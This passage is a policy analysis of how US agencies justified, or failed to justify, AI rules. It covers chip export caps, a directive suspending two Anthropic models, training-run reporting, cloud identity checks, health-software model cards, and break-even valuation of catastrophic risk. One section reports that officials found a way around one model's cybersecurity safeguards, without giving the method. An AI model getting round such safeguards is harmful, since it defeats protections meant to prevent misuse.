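Making that point did not require an impact analysis, because the cap was in the text of the rule. Judging whether the cap was too low is harder, because a critic needs to know how many chips each country would have bought without the rule and how much BIS thought each further shipment would raise the risk of misuse. An agency can state a rule's limits in full without publishing forecasts like these to justify them.

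### How Commerce dropped the export rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the framework and that it had told its staff not to enforce it. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS issued new policy on AI chips at the same time, including a warning about existing controls on how buyers use them. The new policy did not replace the country caps.

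Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce replied that the press release only began a process and was not a final action. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO agreed about the planned repeal but not about the refusal to enforce. Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the framework against anyone and had described no further step that might change that instruction. GAO considered the instruction a final decision and a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the 1996 law that lets Congress overturn agency rules.

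The decision is dated 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement. At that point the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and GAO knew of no step Commerce had taken to repeal or replace it. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later.

GAO's finding doesn't fill the gap in disclosure. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send Congress the rule, a short description, and any cost-benefit analysis it has written, but doesn't require it to write one. Commerce called the framework "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that dropping it would keep the United States ahead in AI. A full analysis would have estimated the sales that American companies stood to regain and how much the risk that BIS had described in January would rise.

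### The suspension of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. On 12 June the government directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

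Anthropic turned both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. An Associated Press report, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), calls the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model.

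The directive named one company and two of its products, so it did not apply generally and was not a regulation under Executive Order 12866. The Congressional Review Act probably would not cover it either. That law excludes rules "of particular applicability", which GAO describes as rules that address an identified entity and consider its specific circumstances.

Most of what the public learned about the reasons came from Anthropic. The company said officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways past the safeguards. Anthropic had an interest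 in describing the problem as small, and outsiders had no official document to compare with its account.

Commerce lifted the controls by 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing them. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained them publicly. Zafar adds that the controls followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, but it is unclear whether the two were connected.

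Even a short analysis would have had to address whether foreign users could do the same things with another company's model, why nationality mattered if an American could use the same method to get past the safeguards, and how many customers would lose access if Anthropic could not separate them by nationality. Officials must have had some view on these questions, since they decided to act and later to stop, but critics had no analysis to check.

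### The White House accord and state statutes

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026), but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

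An agency that wanted to require outside audits of AI developers by regulation would have to list the alternatives, including an obvious one, a voluntary agreement. It would also have to estimate how many companies would carry out proper audits without being forced to. The White House chose a voluntary agreement, so it did not have to compare the two approaches.

State legislatures have gone further than the federal government in imposing binding duties on AI developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January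 2027, has many of the same requirements, and Illinois legislators have passed SB 315.

Executive Order 12866 binds only federal agencies. California's own analysis requirement applies to regulations that state agencies write, not to bills. Legislative staff describe each bill and estimate its cost to the state budget, but they don't have to estimate what developers will spend or how many disasters the law might prevent. The same is largely true of Congress when it writes a federal statute.

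Public debate over a bill can still expose an assumption without an impact analysis. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI bill, in 2024, he challenged the idea that training computation is a good guide to danger. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked experts for advice, and they published a draft for comment before finishing their report in June 2025. Like the argument over India and the Solomon Islands, this debate concerned a number that anyone could read in the bill. Neither bill included an estimate of the size of the risk, so critics had no estimate to challenge.

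### Whether security decisions should be exempt

Officials have three good reasons to want an exemption for some of these decisions.

One obstacle to publishing the analysis behind these decisions is the need for secrecy. A full account of how someone got past Fable 5's safeguards would help others do the same. An estimate of how many chips a hostile government needs for a weapons programme might reveal what American intelligence knows.

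Another is speed. The government sent its directive three days after Anthropic released the models, and an analysis that took months would have come too late.

The third group of decisions outside the requirement involves foreign policy. The 2025 export rule allowed BIS to raise a country's chip cap by up to 100% if its government gave security assurances. If BIS had published what it thought those assurances were worth, foreign governments could have used the figure in the negotiations.

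These arguments justify narrower exemptions than the ones that exist. BIS could have published its estimate of American companies' lost sales without revealing any intelligence. The need for speed can justify acting before publishing an analysis, but the export rule gave most companies four months to comply and postponed some provisions for a year, which left time to publish one. Executive Order 12866 already lets agencies shorten the process in an emergency. In the Anthropic case, the need for speed had passed by July. Officials might still have had to keep the method of bypassing the safeguards secret, but they could have said what kind of harm they feared and what had changed since June.

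A possible compromise is to write the analysis but classify it. Whether the requirement could still be defended on grounds of transparency would depend on who is supposed to check the analysis.

Posner's version of the argument still holds for a classified document, because presidential staff with security clearances and members of the congressional intelligence committees could check it. Sunstein's psychological argument also holds, since it does not depend on publication.

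The argument that impact analysis lets outsiders challenge an agency's assumptions fails when the analysis is classified. A chip maker can't point out that BIS has misjudged demand in India if it can't see the forecast, and a biologist can't dispute a secret estimate of how much an AI model helps someone make a weapon. The people who can read the analysis mostly work for the same government, and many of them share its view of the threat. Later declassification would help historians and might make officials more careful, but it would come too late for companies and campaigners who want to change the decision.

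Agencies could instead publish the costs, the alternatives and the main assumptions, and classify only the evidence that an adversary could use. Outsiders would see what officials had assumed about the threat, though not all the reasons for it. This would preserve most of the transparency used to defend impact analysis. It suits a rule such as the export framework better than a directive about one weakness in one model.

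### Reviewing a risk before anyone proposes a rule

The duty to analyse starts only when an agency drafts a rule. If no agency drafts one, officials never have to write down why they think doing nothing is better. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this gap matters most for catastrophic risks, because governments are more likely to make them worse by neglect than by a badly designed rule.

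He gives three reasons to expect neglect. No agency is responsible for advanced AI the way the EPA is for air pollution. Most of the people at risk cannot vote in American elections, because they live abroad or have not been born. People also reason badly about small probabilities. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike looks negligible within a president's term, but over 50,000 years it adds up to about 5%.

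Livermore wants the president to order a government-wide review, which OIRA would lead with help from other agencies. Officials would list catastrophic risks, including those from AI, and compare the costs and benefits of possible responses. They would take at least one round of public comments. The review could lead to a proposed rule, a request to Congress for a new law, or money for research. After clearing the backlog, OIRA would repeat the review regularly.

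OIRA has started the process itself before. John Graham, who ran the office under President George W. Bush, sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" about actions they ought to consider. One urged the Food and Drug Administration to proceed with trans fat labels. Under President Obama, when Sunstein ran the office, agencies searched their existing rules for improvements and found several hundred, with expected savings in the billions of dollars. Livermore admits that both efforts partly served the politics of the day and may have taken staff away from more valuable work.

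Public comment is the most useful part of the process for exposing assumptions. Livermore contrasts Circular A-4, which OMB opened to comment and peer review, with the Obama administration's estimate of the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide, which officials prepared in private. He thinks the carbon estimate would have had more legitimacy if outsiders had been able to comment on it. In a public review of AI risk, commenters could ask officials to defend the 10^26 threshold, or the decision not to regulate at all, before anyone had settled on a policy.

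The proposal has serious limits, some of which Livermore sets out. OIRA already struggles to review the rules it receives, so he wants Congress to pay for more staff. The review would also depend on a president who wants it, and the next president could end it as easily as Trump ended Biden's AI order. OIRA could recommend action but could not make an agency or Congress follow the advice.

Livermore also assumed that agencies were unlikely to increase catastrophic risks through their own actions. That assumption looks weaker since May 2025, when Commerce stopped enforcing the framework. If BIS was right about what hostile governments could do with advanced chips and model weights, that decision increased a catastrophic risk. A periodic review might eventually have examined the decision, but Livermore's proposal would not have required Commerce to publish an analysis before it issued the press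 release.

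## What US agencies disclosed when they proposed AI rules

Agencies put some AI policies through notice and comment. These cases test the premise that an agency required to analyze a rule's impact will state the assumptions behind its choice. In three proposals between January 2024 and December 2025, officials wrote a good deal about what companies would spend or save but almost nothing about how much harm each rule would prevent or allow.

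### The proposal to make AI developers report training runs

In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 into a standing regulation. Under the draft (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. So would anyone acquiring a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that peak could perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

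BIS would then send the company questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to find dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The company would have 30 days to answer.

Most of the reasons BIS gave concern the armed forces, because the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for its proposed rule, covers supplies for national defence. Makers of military equipment want to build AI models into their products, so the government needs to know whether suitable models exist, whether they work reliably and whether an enemy could hack them. To assess the risk of misuse, BIS also wanted test results on whether a model makes biological weapons easier for terrorists to develop, finds and exploits software flaws, or can copy itself.

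BIS did not estimate how likely these dangers were, how much damage they might do, or how far quarterly reports would reduce the risk. It put no value on the rule's benefits. It invited comments on other ways to get timely reports, but it did not compare the costs of any alternatives, such as yearly reports, a lower threshold, or a repeat of the mandatory survey it had sent to AI developers in January 2024. BIS could have described how long companies took to answer that survey and how useful the answers were, without identifying any company.

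Commerce officials described the purpose differently in public. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes Thea Kendler, who signed the proposal, as saying that the department was developing a system to identify new capabilities at the frontier of AI research. The benefit would be fewer failures in military equipment if the main aim was to supply the armed forces with reliable models, or a lower chance of disaster if it was early warning of a dangerous model. BIS did not explain how much weight it gave to each aim, so readers could not judge whether the rule suited its purpose.

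BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, a figure it gave because the Paperwork Reduction Act makes agencies estimate the time people spend on federal forms. It also thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it gave that count to show that the rule would spare small businesses, as the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires. BIS produced neither figure for Executive Order 12866. It wrote one sentence about the order, which recorded that the rule was a "significant regulatory action".

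The 5,000 hours come to about 333 for each of the 15 companies, or two months of one person's time. BIS did not show how it reached the total. It did say that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule would have done little at first, and its effect depended on how many later models crossed the threshold. BIS expected the number of companies to grow, but noted that Commerce would update the thresholds, which might limit the growth. It published no forecast that readers could use as a baseline.

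### Why a cheap rule needed so little analysis

At the time, a rule needed an annual effect of at least $200 million to require a full analysis. Even at $1,000 an hour, the paperwork would have cost companies only $5 million, so unless BIS had missed some very large cost, only the benefits could have been large enough to require one.

Benefits count toward that amount, and Executive Order 12866 doesn't exclude unestimated ones, since it covers rules that "may" have a large annual effect. If officials had thought the reports would cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 1 in 5,000, the expected benefit would have been $200 million a year, enough to require a full analysis. But the order doesn't explain how to count an unestimated benefit, so officials would need a rough estimate to find out whether a full analysis was required.

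The order's other test covers only material harm that the rule itself would cause to the economy, public health or similar interests. A rule that might greatly protect public health therefore has to meet the dollar threshold to qualify.

A cheap rule against a possible catastrophe can therefore get almost no analysis, even though an expensive rule against a minor harm can get a full one. The published notice omits even the short assessment that BIS had to give OIRA.

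Basing the requirement on a rule's economic size makes sense because agencies have few analysts, and a useless rule that costs $5 million a year wastes at most that amount. It may also be unreasonable to demand an estimate of a rule's benefits when the rule's purpose is to gather the information needed to make that estimate. BIS wanted the reports partly so that the government could decide whether to take further action.

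A cheap rule can still fail by being too weak. Officials might collect reports for years and believe they had the danger under control while most of it remained. The resulting harm could far exceed the cost of the paperwork. Readers are more likely to notice this risk if the agency has compared its rule with stronger ones. BIS could have helped them notice it without estimating any probabilities, by describing what kind of test result would lead the government to act or by publishing a break-even calculation.

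One alternative would be to require a full analysis whenever an agency cites a catastrophic harm as a reason for its rule. That would have covered this proposal, since BIS cited biological weapons. But it would give agencies a reason to mention fewer dangers, which would make their notices less candid.

### The comments and the end of the proposal

BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report, how to collect and store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar objected to the thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and argued that a test based on computing power could miss capable models and burden open-source projects.

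BIS's text supports her point about missed models. BIS defined the models that worried it by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make weapons, but it based the reporting requirement on computing power alone. Biden's order had set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. BIS left those models to a separate survey, even though it had named biological weapons among the dangers.

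Her point about open-source projects is weaker, at least for 2024. BIS expected the rule to reach only well-funded technology companies, because few others could afford so much computing. BIS had not published the forecast needed to judge whether that would remain true as computing became cheaper.

As with the export rule's chip caps, critics could dispute the number in the rule but not the view of the risk behind it.

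BIS had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it on 20 January 2025, and it does not seem to have adopted one since. The proposal seems to have ended because the president changed, not because a commenter exposed an error.

### The proposal to check cloud customers

Eight months before it proposed the reporting rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a much fuller analysis of a proposed rule on cloud computing. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

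Commerce recorded this rule, too, only as "significant", but still prepared a regulatory impact analysis with seven categories of cost, from reading the rule to processing reports. It estimated most of these costs by multiplying the number of firms by the hours of work and an hourly wage, doubled to cover benefits and overheads. The estimated total was between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

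The top of that range is more than 600 times the bottom, mainly because Commerce did not know how many firms the rule would affect. For the low estimate, it counted 25 core providers and assumed they had no American resellers. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the Census Bureau's data, although it thought most of them don't resell cloud services and so would not be affected.

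Because Commerce published these assumptions, a reader can recalculate the total with different ones. Dividing each total by the number of firms gives about $10,800 per firm at the low end and $93,500 at the high end. A reader who counts only the 25 core providers but accepts the higher cost per firm gets a total of about $2.3 million.

That reader might then question the cost per firm. Commerce estimated that identifying and verifying a customer and keeping the records would take an average of 20 minutes of staff time. If that means 20 minutes per customer, a provider with 100,000 new foreign customers a year would need about 33,000 hours, which would cost far more than $93,500. The four large providers that Commerce said dominate the market may well have that many new customers. Software could do much of the checking, but publishing the calculation still lets readers raise objections like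 this one.

The top estimate was below the January 2024 threshold for a full analysis but is above today's threshold of $100 million, so officials might now have to treat the same proposal as economically significant.

The Commerce Department disclosed less about the reports on AI training. It estimated that each one would take 20 minutes, but it left the technical definition of a reportable model to later rules, so nobody could estimate how many reports companies would have to write.

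Commerce gave no dollar figure for the benefits, explaining that it lacked the data, but described the potential costs of attacks as "undoubtedly high". It left out how many attacks the identity checks would stop, which is the most important assumption because the cost of an attack supports the rule only if the checks would have prevented it. When Commerce first consulted on the idea in 2021, it received 21 comments. Some commenters argued that skilled attackers would get around the checks. Others warned that Commerce's proposed power to restrict some foreign customers would drive business to foreign providers. Commerce acknowledged these arguments in its 2024 notice but did not estimate how many attackers would evade the checks or how many customers would leave.

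Commerce considered two alternatives, exempting small firms and doing nothing, but did not estimate the cost of either. It rejected the exemption because attackers could move to the exempt firms. It rejected doing nothing because two presidential orders had told it to propose a rule. The presidents did not have to analyse those orders, so nobody had to compare the rule with having no rule.

### The health software rule and its proposed repeal

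The health department's rules make it possible to compare an agency's figures when it adds a duty with its figures when it removes one. In January 2024 the department's health software office, ONC, adopted *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a final rule that set new conditions for the software it certifies. Some of that software includes tools that predict, for example, which patients are likely to develop an infection. Developers have to give users detailed "source attribute" information about these tools, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). Officials call this information an AI "model card".

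Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products. The rule therefore affects most American patients.

In December 2025 the same office, by then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop the model cards. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. The office estimated that the whole package would save developers $1.53 billion in present value at a 7% discount rate. It expected developers to spend nothing on the change, and the only cost it counted was $284,132 for the time 644 people would spend reading the proposal.

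The $1.53 billion estimate depends on the assumption that the old requirements would have lasted forever. Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) reports that $650 million of the savings would come in the first five years, which leaves at least $880 million, more than half the total, for later years. The office has rewritten its certification requirements several times since 2010, so these seem unlikely to have survived unchanged. However, a 3% discount rate would have raised the total, so the office did not choose the rate that made the repeal look best.

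The estimated cost of adding the duty and the estimated savings from removing it should roughly agree, because ASTP/ONC based its savings on the cost estimates in its earlier rules. Agreement wouldn't show that either estimate is right. If the office overestimated the cost of model cards in 2024, it repeated the error in 2025. Asking developers what they had spent since the rule took effect would be a better check. The $1.53 billion figure covers the whole package, so it can't be compared with the cost of the model cards alone.

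The two decisions are harder to reconcile on benefits. According to Mintz, the office adopted the 2024 requirements to let users see more of how developers had built their AI tools. If that information was useful to doctors and hospitals, the repeal would take away a benefit, but ASTP/ONC expected no such loss. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* explains that the office saw no demonstrated clinical value in the cards and wanted to follow the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The office may be right about their clinical value, but outsiders can't check without evidence of how doctors used the cards.

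ASTP/ONC also wrote that it did not expect the changes to alter how developers build the functions it had been certifying. This is hard to reconcile with the savings it estimated, since developers who keep writing model cards save little of that work. If they stop, users lose the information. Developers could save some money either way by testing and certifying fewer features, but ASTP/ONC's total does not separate those savings from the ones that would leave doctors knowing less about the tools they use.

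Comments closed on 27 February 2026. In late August, ASTP/ONC's web page *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described the repeal as a proposed rule.

### What each proposal let a reader see

| | Reports on training runs (2024) | Checks on cloud customers (2024) | Repeal of health software rules (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost or saving for companies | 5,000 hours a year, with no dollar figure | $270,672 to $171.7 million a year | $1.53 billion saved in present value |
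| Basis for that figure | Not given | Number of firms, hours and wages | Costs forecast in earlier rules |
| Harm | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, with no probabilities | Cyberattacks, with no estimate of how many | None expected from the repeal |
| Dollar value of benefits | None | None, for lack of data | None apart from the savings |
| Missing assumption that matters most | How far the reports would reduce the risk | How many attacks the checks would stop | What doctors and patients lose without model cards |

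## How an analysis can value an averted AI catastrophe

When BIS proposed in 2024 to make AI developers report their training runs, it did not estimate how much the reports would reduce the chance of a disaster, and perhaps nobody could have. If officials can't state the most important assumption, requiring them to publish their assumptions achieves little for rules of this kind, no matter how many such rules the requirement covers.

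Break-even analysis is the standard way around the problem. Under the 2003 wording of OMB's *Circular A-4*, now back in force (quoted here from a 2023 copy marked up with the draft revision), an agency that can't quantify an important benefit should ask "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's net benefits fall to zero. The agency should also state its assumptions clearly enough for a qualified outsider to see how it reached its conclusions.

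### The formula

Suppose a rule costs *C* dollars a year and a disaster would cause a loss worth *L* dollars. The yearly chance of the disaster is *p*₀ without the rule and *p*₁ with it. The rule lowers the expected loss from *p*₀ × *L* to *p*₁ × *L*, so its yearly benefit is (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*. It covers its costs when that benefit is at least *C*, which means:

required fall in the yearly probability = *C* / *L*

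An agency can calculate this without knowing either probability. It needs only the cost of the rule and the size of the loss.

The formula treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as being as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid ruin, and for them a smaller drop in the probability would be enough to justify the rule. The formula also assumes that the rule makes the disaster less likely but not less severe. If the rule would also limit the damage, for example by giving the government earlier warning, the agency should compare the total expected loss with and without the rule.

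### The reporting rule as an example

BIS expected companies to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The other inputs in this example are assumptions. If an hour costs $150, the reports cost $750,000 a year. If the disaster would kill a million Americans, and the value of a statistical life is $13 million, the loss is $13 trillion. The rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by about 1 in 17 million, which is the yearly cost divided by the loss.

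Critics of the rule would say that paperwork is the smallest of its costs. If the rule also caused $1 billion a year in lost innovation, the probability of catastrophe would have to fall by about 1 in 13,000 for the rule to break even. That is over a thousand times the fall needed to cover paperwork alone, so the dispute between supporters and opponents should be mostly about lost innovation.

The value of a statistical life matters much less. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* gives the official 2021 figures as $11.8 million at the Department of Transportation, about $12.1 million at the Department of Health and Human Services and about $12.2 million at the EPA. Agencies raise these figures as prices and incomes grow, so $13 million is a reasonable round number, but a real analysis would have to use the agency's current figure. The Department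 of Transportation also published a range, from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Across that range, the required fall varies only from 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 16,500.

Where the victims live matters more. If the million deaths were spread evenly over the world's population, only about 40,000 would be American. An agency that counted only those deaths could justify the $1 billion version of the rule only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least about 1 in 520. Under the 2003 circular, agencies focus on effects in the United States, so officials would have to say whether they were assuming a domestic or a global disaster.

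Omitting the $1 billion is also harder to justify than it looks. A report prevents a disaster only if somebody acts on it, perhaps by delaying a model or ordering better security, and that action has its own cost. An analyst who counts the lives saved by that action but counts only the paperwork as a cost makes the rule look better than it is.

Readers who find it hard to judge trillions of dollars may find it easier to judge whether the rule is worth its cost per person. Shared among 330 million Americans, the $1 billion version costs each person about $3 a year. To break even, it must lower each person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 4.3 million.

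### How large the risk is to begin with

A rule cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe by even 1 in 13,000 if the baseline risk is smaller than that, so an agency should compare the required reduction with the baseline.

| Yearly chance of the disaster without the rule (assumed) | Share the rule must remove if it costs $750,000 | Share it must remove if it costs $1 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006% | 7.7% |
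| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 77% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | Impossible |
| 1 in 10 million | 58% | Impossible |

Two people could agree on every cost and still disagree about the rule because they assume different baseline risks. Someone who thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 might accept that good reporting could remove 8% of it, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 must reject the expensive version of the rule, even if it worked perfectly.

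The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley use, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential at 10% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 950 a year, close to the top row. Ord reached 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it leads to such a catastrophe. Both numbers are his own judgement, but because he published them separately, a critic can replace either one.

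For AI, the baseline also depends on whether analysts describe the present or forecast the future. BIS said that almost no existing model crossed its reporting threshold, so a baseline that held 2024 conditions constant would have shown almost no danger for the rule to reduce. In its explanation of the final revision to Circular A-4, OMB (2023) rejected a reviewer's proposal to treat the status quo as the default unless an agency had evidence for a different baseline, and asked for the best forecast of the world without the rule. That seems right for a technology that changes this quickly, but it gives officials more freedom to choose a baseline that suits them, so they need to publish the forecast.

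### Disasters that are years away

Discounting lowers the present value of a future loss, so the required reduction in its probability grows in proportion. The table shows the present value of a future $13 trillion loss.

| When the disaster would happen | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $11.8 trillion | $11.2 trillion | $9.3 trillion |
| In 30 years | $7.2 trillion | $5.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
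| In 100 years | $1.8 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.015 trillion |

For a disaster 30 years away, the $1 billion version of the reporting rule must lower the probability of disaster by 1 in 7,200 to break even at a 2% discount rate, and by 1 in 1,700 at 7%. For a disaster five years away, it must lower the probability by 1 in 11,800 at 2% and 1 in 9,300 at 7%. The choice of discount rate therefore matters little to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, but a great deal to those who expect it in the middle of the century or later.

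Even at 30 years, an analyst can offset much of the discounting by assuming that the value of a life rises with income. People pay more for safety as they get richer, which is why the EPA adjusts its value of a statistical life for income growth. If real incomes grew by 2% a year and the value of a life rose in proportion, the growth would cancel a 2% discount rate. It would offset less than a third of a 7% rate. An agency that discounts future deaths at 7% and also keeps the value of a life at today's level makes the monetary value of those deaths look smaller in two ways, and a reader would have to check both assumptions to notice.

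The 7% rate has critics on the right as well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, called it "at best, a crude rule of thumb". It also pointed out that market interest rates leave out the preferences of young children and people not yet born, and said OMB was arbitrary to exclude these groups when federal rules are sure to affect them.

### A pandemic and a dirty bomb

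Shulman and Thornley apply the break-even method to pandemics like COVID-19. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in October 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put the yearly chance at 1%, because pandemics this bad have come about once a century, so spending $32 billion a year would have to remove a fifth of the risk to break even. They think this is easily achievable, and their list of measures against pandemics would cost less than $32 billion a year.

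A critic could object that one or two events are weak evidence for a yearly rate, or that the $16 trillion estimate is out of date because it relied on a projection of 625,000 American deaths, while the confirmed count later passed 1.2 million. These are ordinary disagreements about evidence, but AI has no past disaster from which to estimate either the cost or the frequency.

The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already requires American insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one scenario from the program's 2024 request for data. A car bomb made of 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which a light wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to report their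 likely losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

The detail makes the answers checkable. An insurer knows which buildings it covers downwind of that corner, but it would have to guess its losses from "a dirty bomb in a large city." The scenario yields only the insured part of *L* and doesn't give the probability of the attack, but the insured loss is most of what a break-even calculation needs. For its reporting rule, BIS could have described one cyberattack or one release of a pathogen in the same detail and asked outside experts to estimate the damage in dollars.

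### From small risks to mass death

The $13 million figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it by a million deaths may seem to go far beyond what the evidence supports.

Applying the $13 million figure to a catastrophe is less of a stretch for each individual than it looks. At the break-even point in the $1 billion example, no one's risk changes by as much as one in a million, which is less than the changes in risk used to estimate the figure. The method would fail if an agency used it to price certain death, since hardly anyone could pay $13 million to avoid it. At that value, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $4.3 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year. No country could spend that much, so the total makes sense only when an analyst multiplies it by a small probability.

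The harder problem is that a million people dying together can cause losses that a million separate deaths would not. Hospitals and power grids may stop working, and survivors lose whole families and towns. Surveys about personal risk don't measure these losses. Cutler and Summers's $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 shows how much they could add, since it is higher than the $13 trillion in the example despite fewer projected deaths.

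The manner of death may matter too. The EPA and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because dying of cancer tends to be worse. Shulman and Thornley suggest treating deaths from engineered pandemics and nuclear winter the same way. These corrections all raise *L*, so an agency that uses the ordinary value probably requires too large a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The agency would be more honest to say so than to invent a multiplier.

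Future generations have no willingness to pay, because they don't exist yet. If humanity died out, the standard method would count the people killed but not the people who would never be born. Some philosophers consider those missing lives by far the greatest part of the loss, while others think that failing to create someone harms nobody. A dollar figure can't settle this disagreement, and an agency that added one for unborn people would hide a moral position inside *L*. It could instead give the result for people alive today and describe the loss of future lives in words.

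### When the worst cases dominate

A million deaths is one scenario out of many. A fuller analysis would list disasters of every size, multiply the harm from each by its probability and add up the results. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that this sum can grow without limit.

The trouble comes from a fat tail, where extreme events are rare but much more likely than in a bell curve. In the invented figures below, each disaster is ten times larger than the one above it. It is also 20 times less likely in the thin-tailed case, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

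| Deaths | Yearly chance, thin tail | Expected deaths | Yearly chance, fat tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| 1 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1.3 | 1 in 12,500 | 80 |
| 10 million | 1 in 16 million | 0.6 | 1 in 62,500 | 160 |
| 100 million | 1 in 320 million | 0.3 | 1 in 312,500 | 320 |

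With the thin tail, the total is about 20 expected deaths a year, and leaving out disasters that kill more than 100,000 people would change it little. With the fat tail, the total is 630, and half of it comes from the last row. Adding a row for a billion deaths would double the total again. Both cases have the same figures for the smallest disaster, which is the only one anyone is likely to have observed.

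Weitzman's example was climate change, as Phillips-Robins (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law and AI. Scientists gave a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, most of that 5% lies just above five degrees. If they have a fat tail, the chance of warming by more than ten degrees is greater than 1%. The evidence didn't show which distribution was right.

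Economists also assume that a dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, so a disaster that leaves survivors with almost nothing counts for more than its dollar cost. Weitzman proved that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and preferences, the expected loss becomes infinite, which would imply that society should spend nearly everything it has on reducing the risk.

Phillips-Robins doesn't accept that conclusion, because extinction limits how much people can lose, and people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things. But once analysts cap the loss, the answer depends heavily on where they set the cap. He concludes that officials should treat the totals as hints about which direction to move in.

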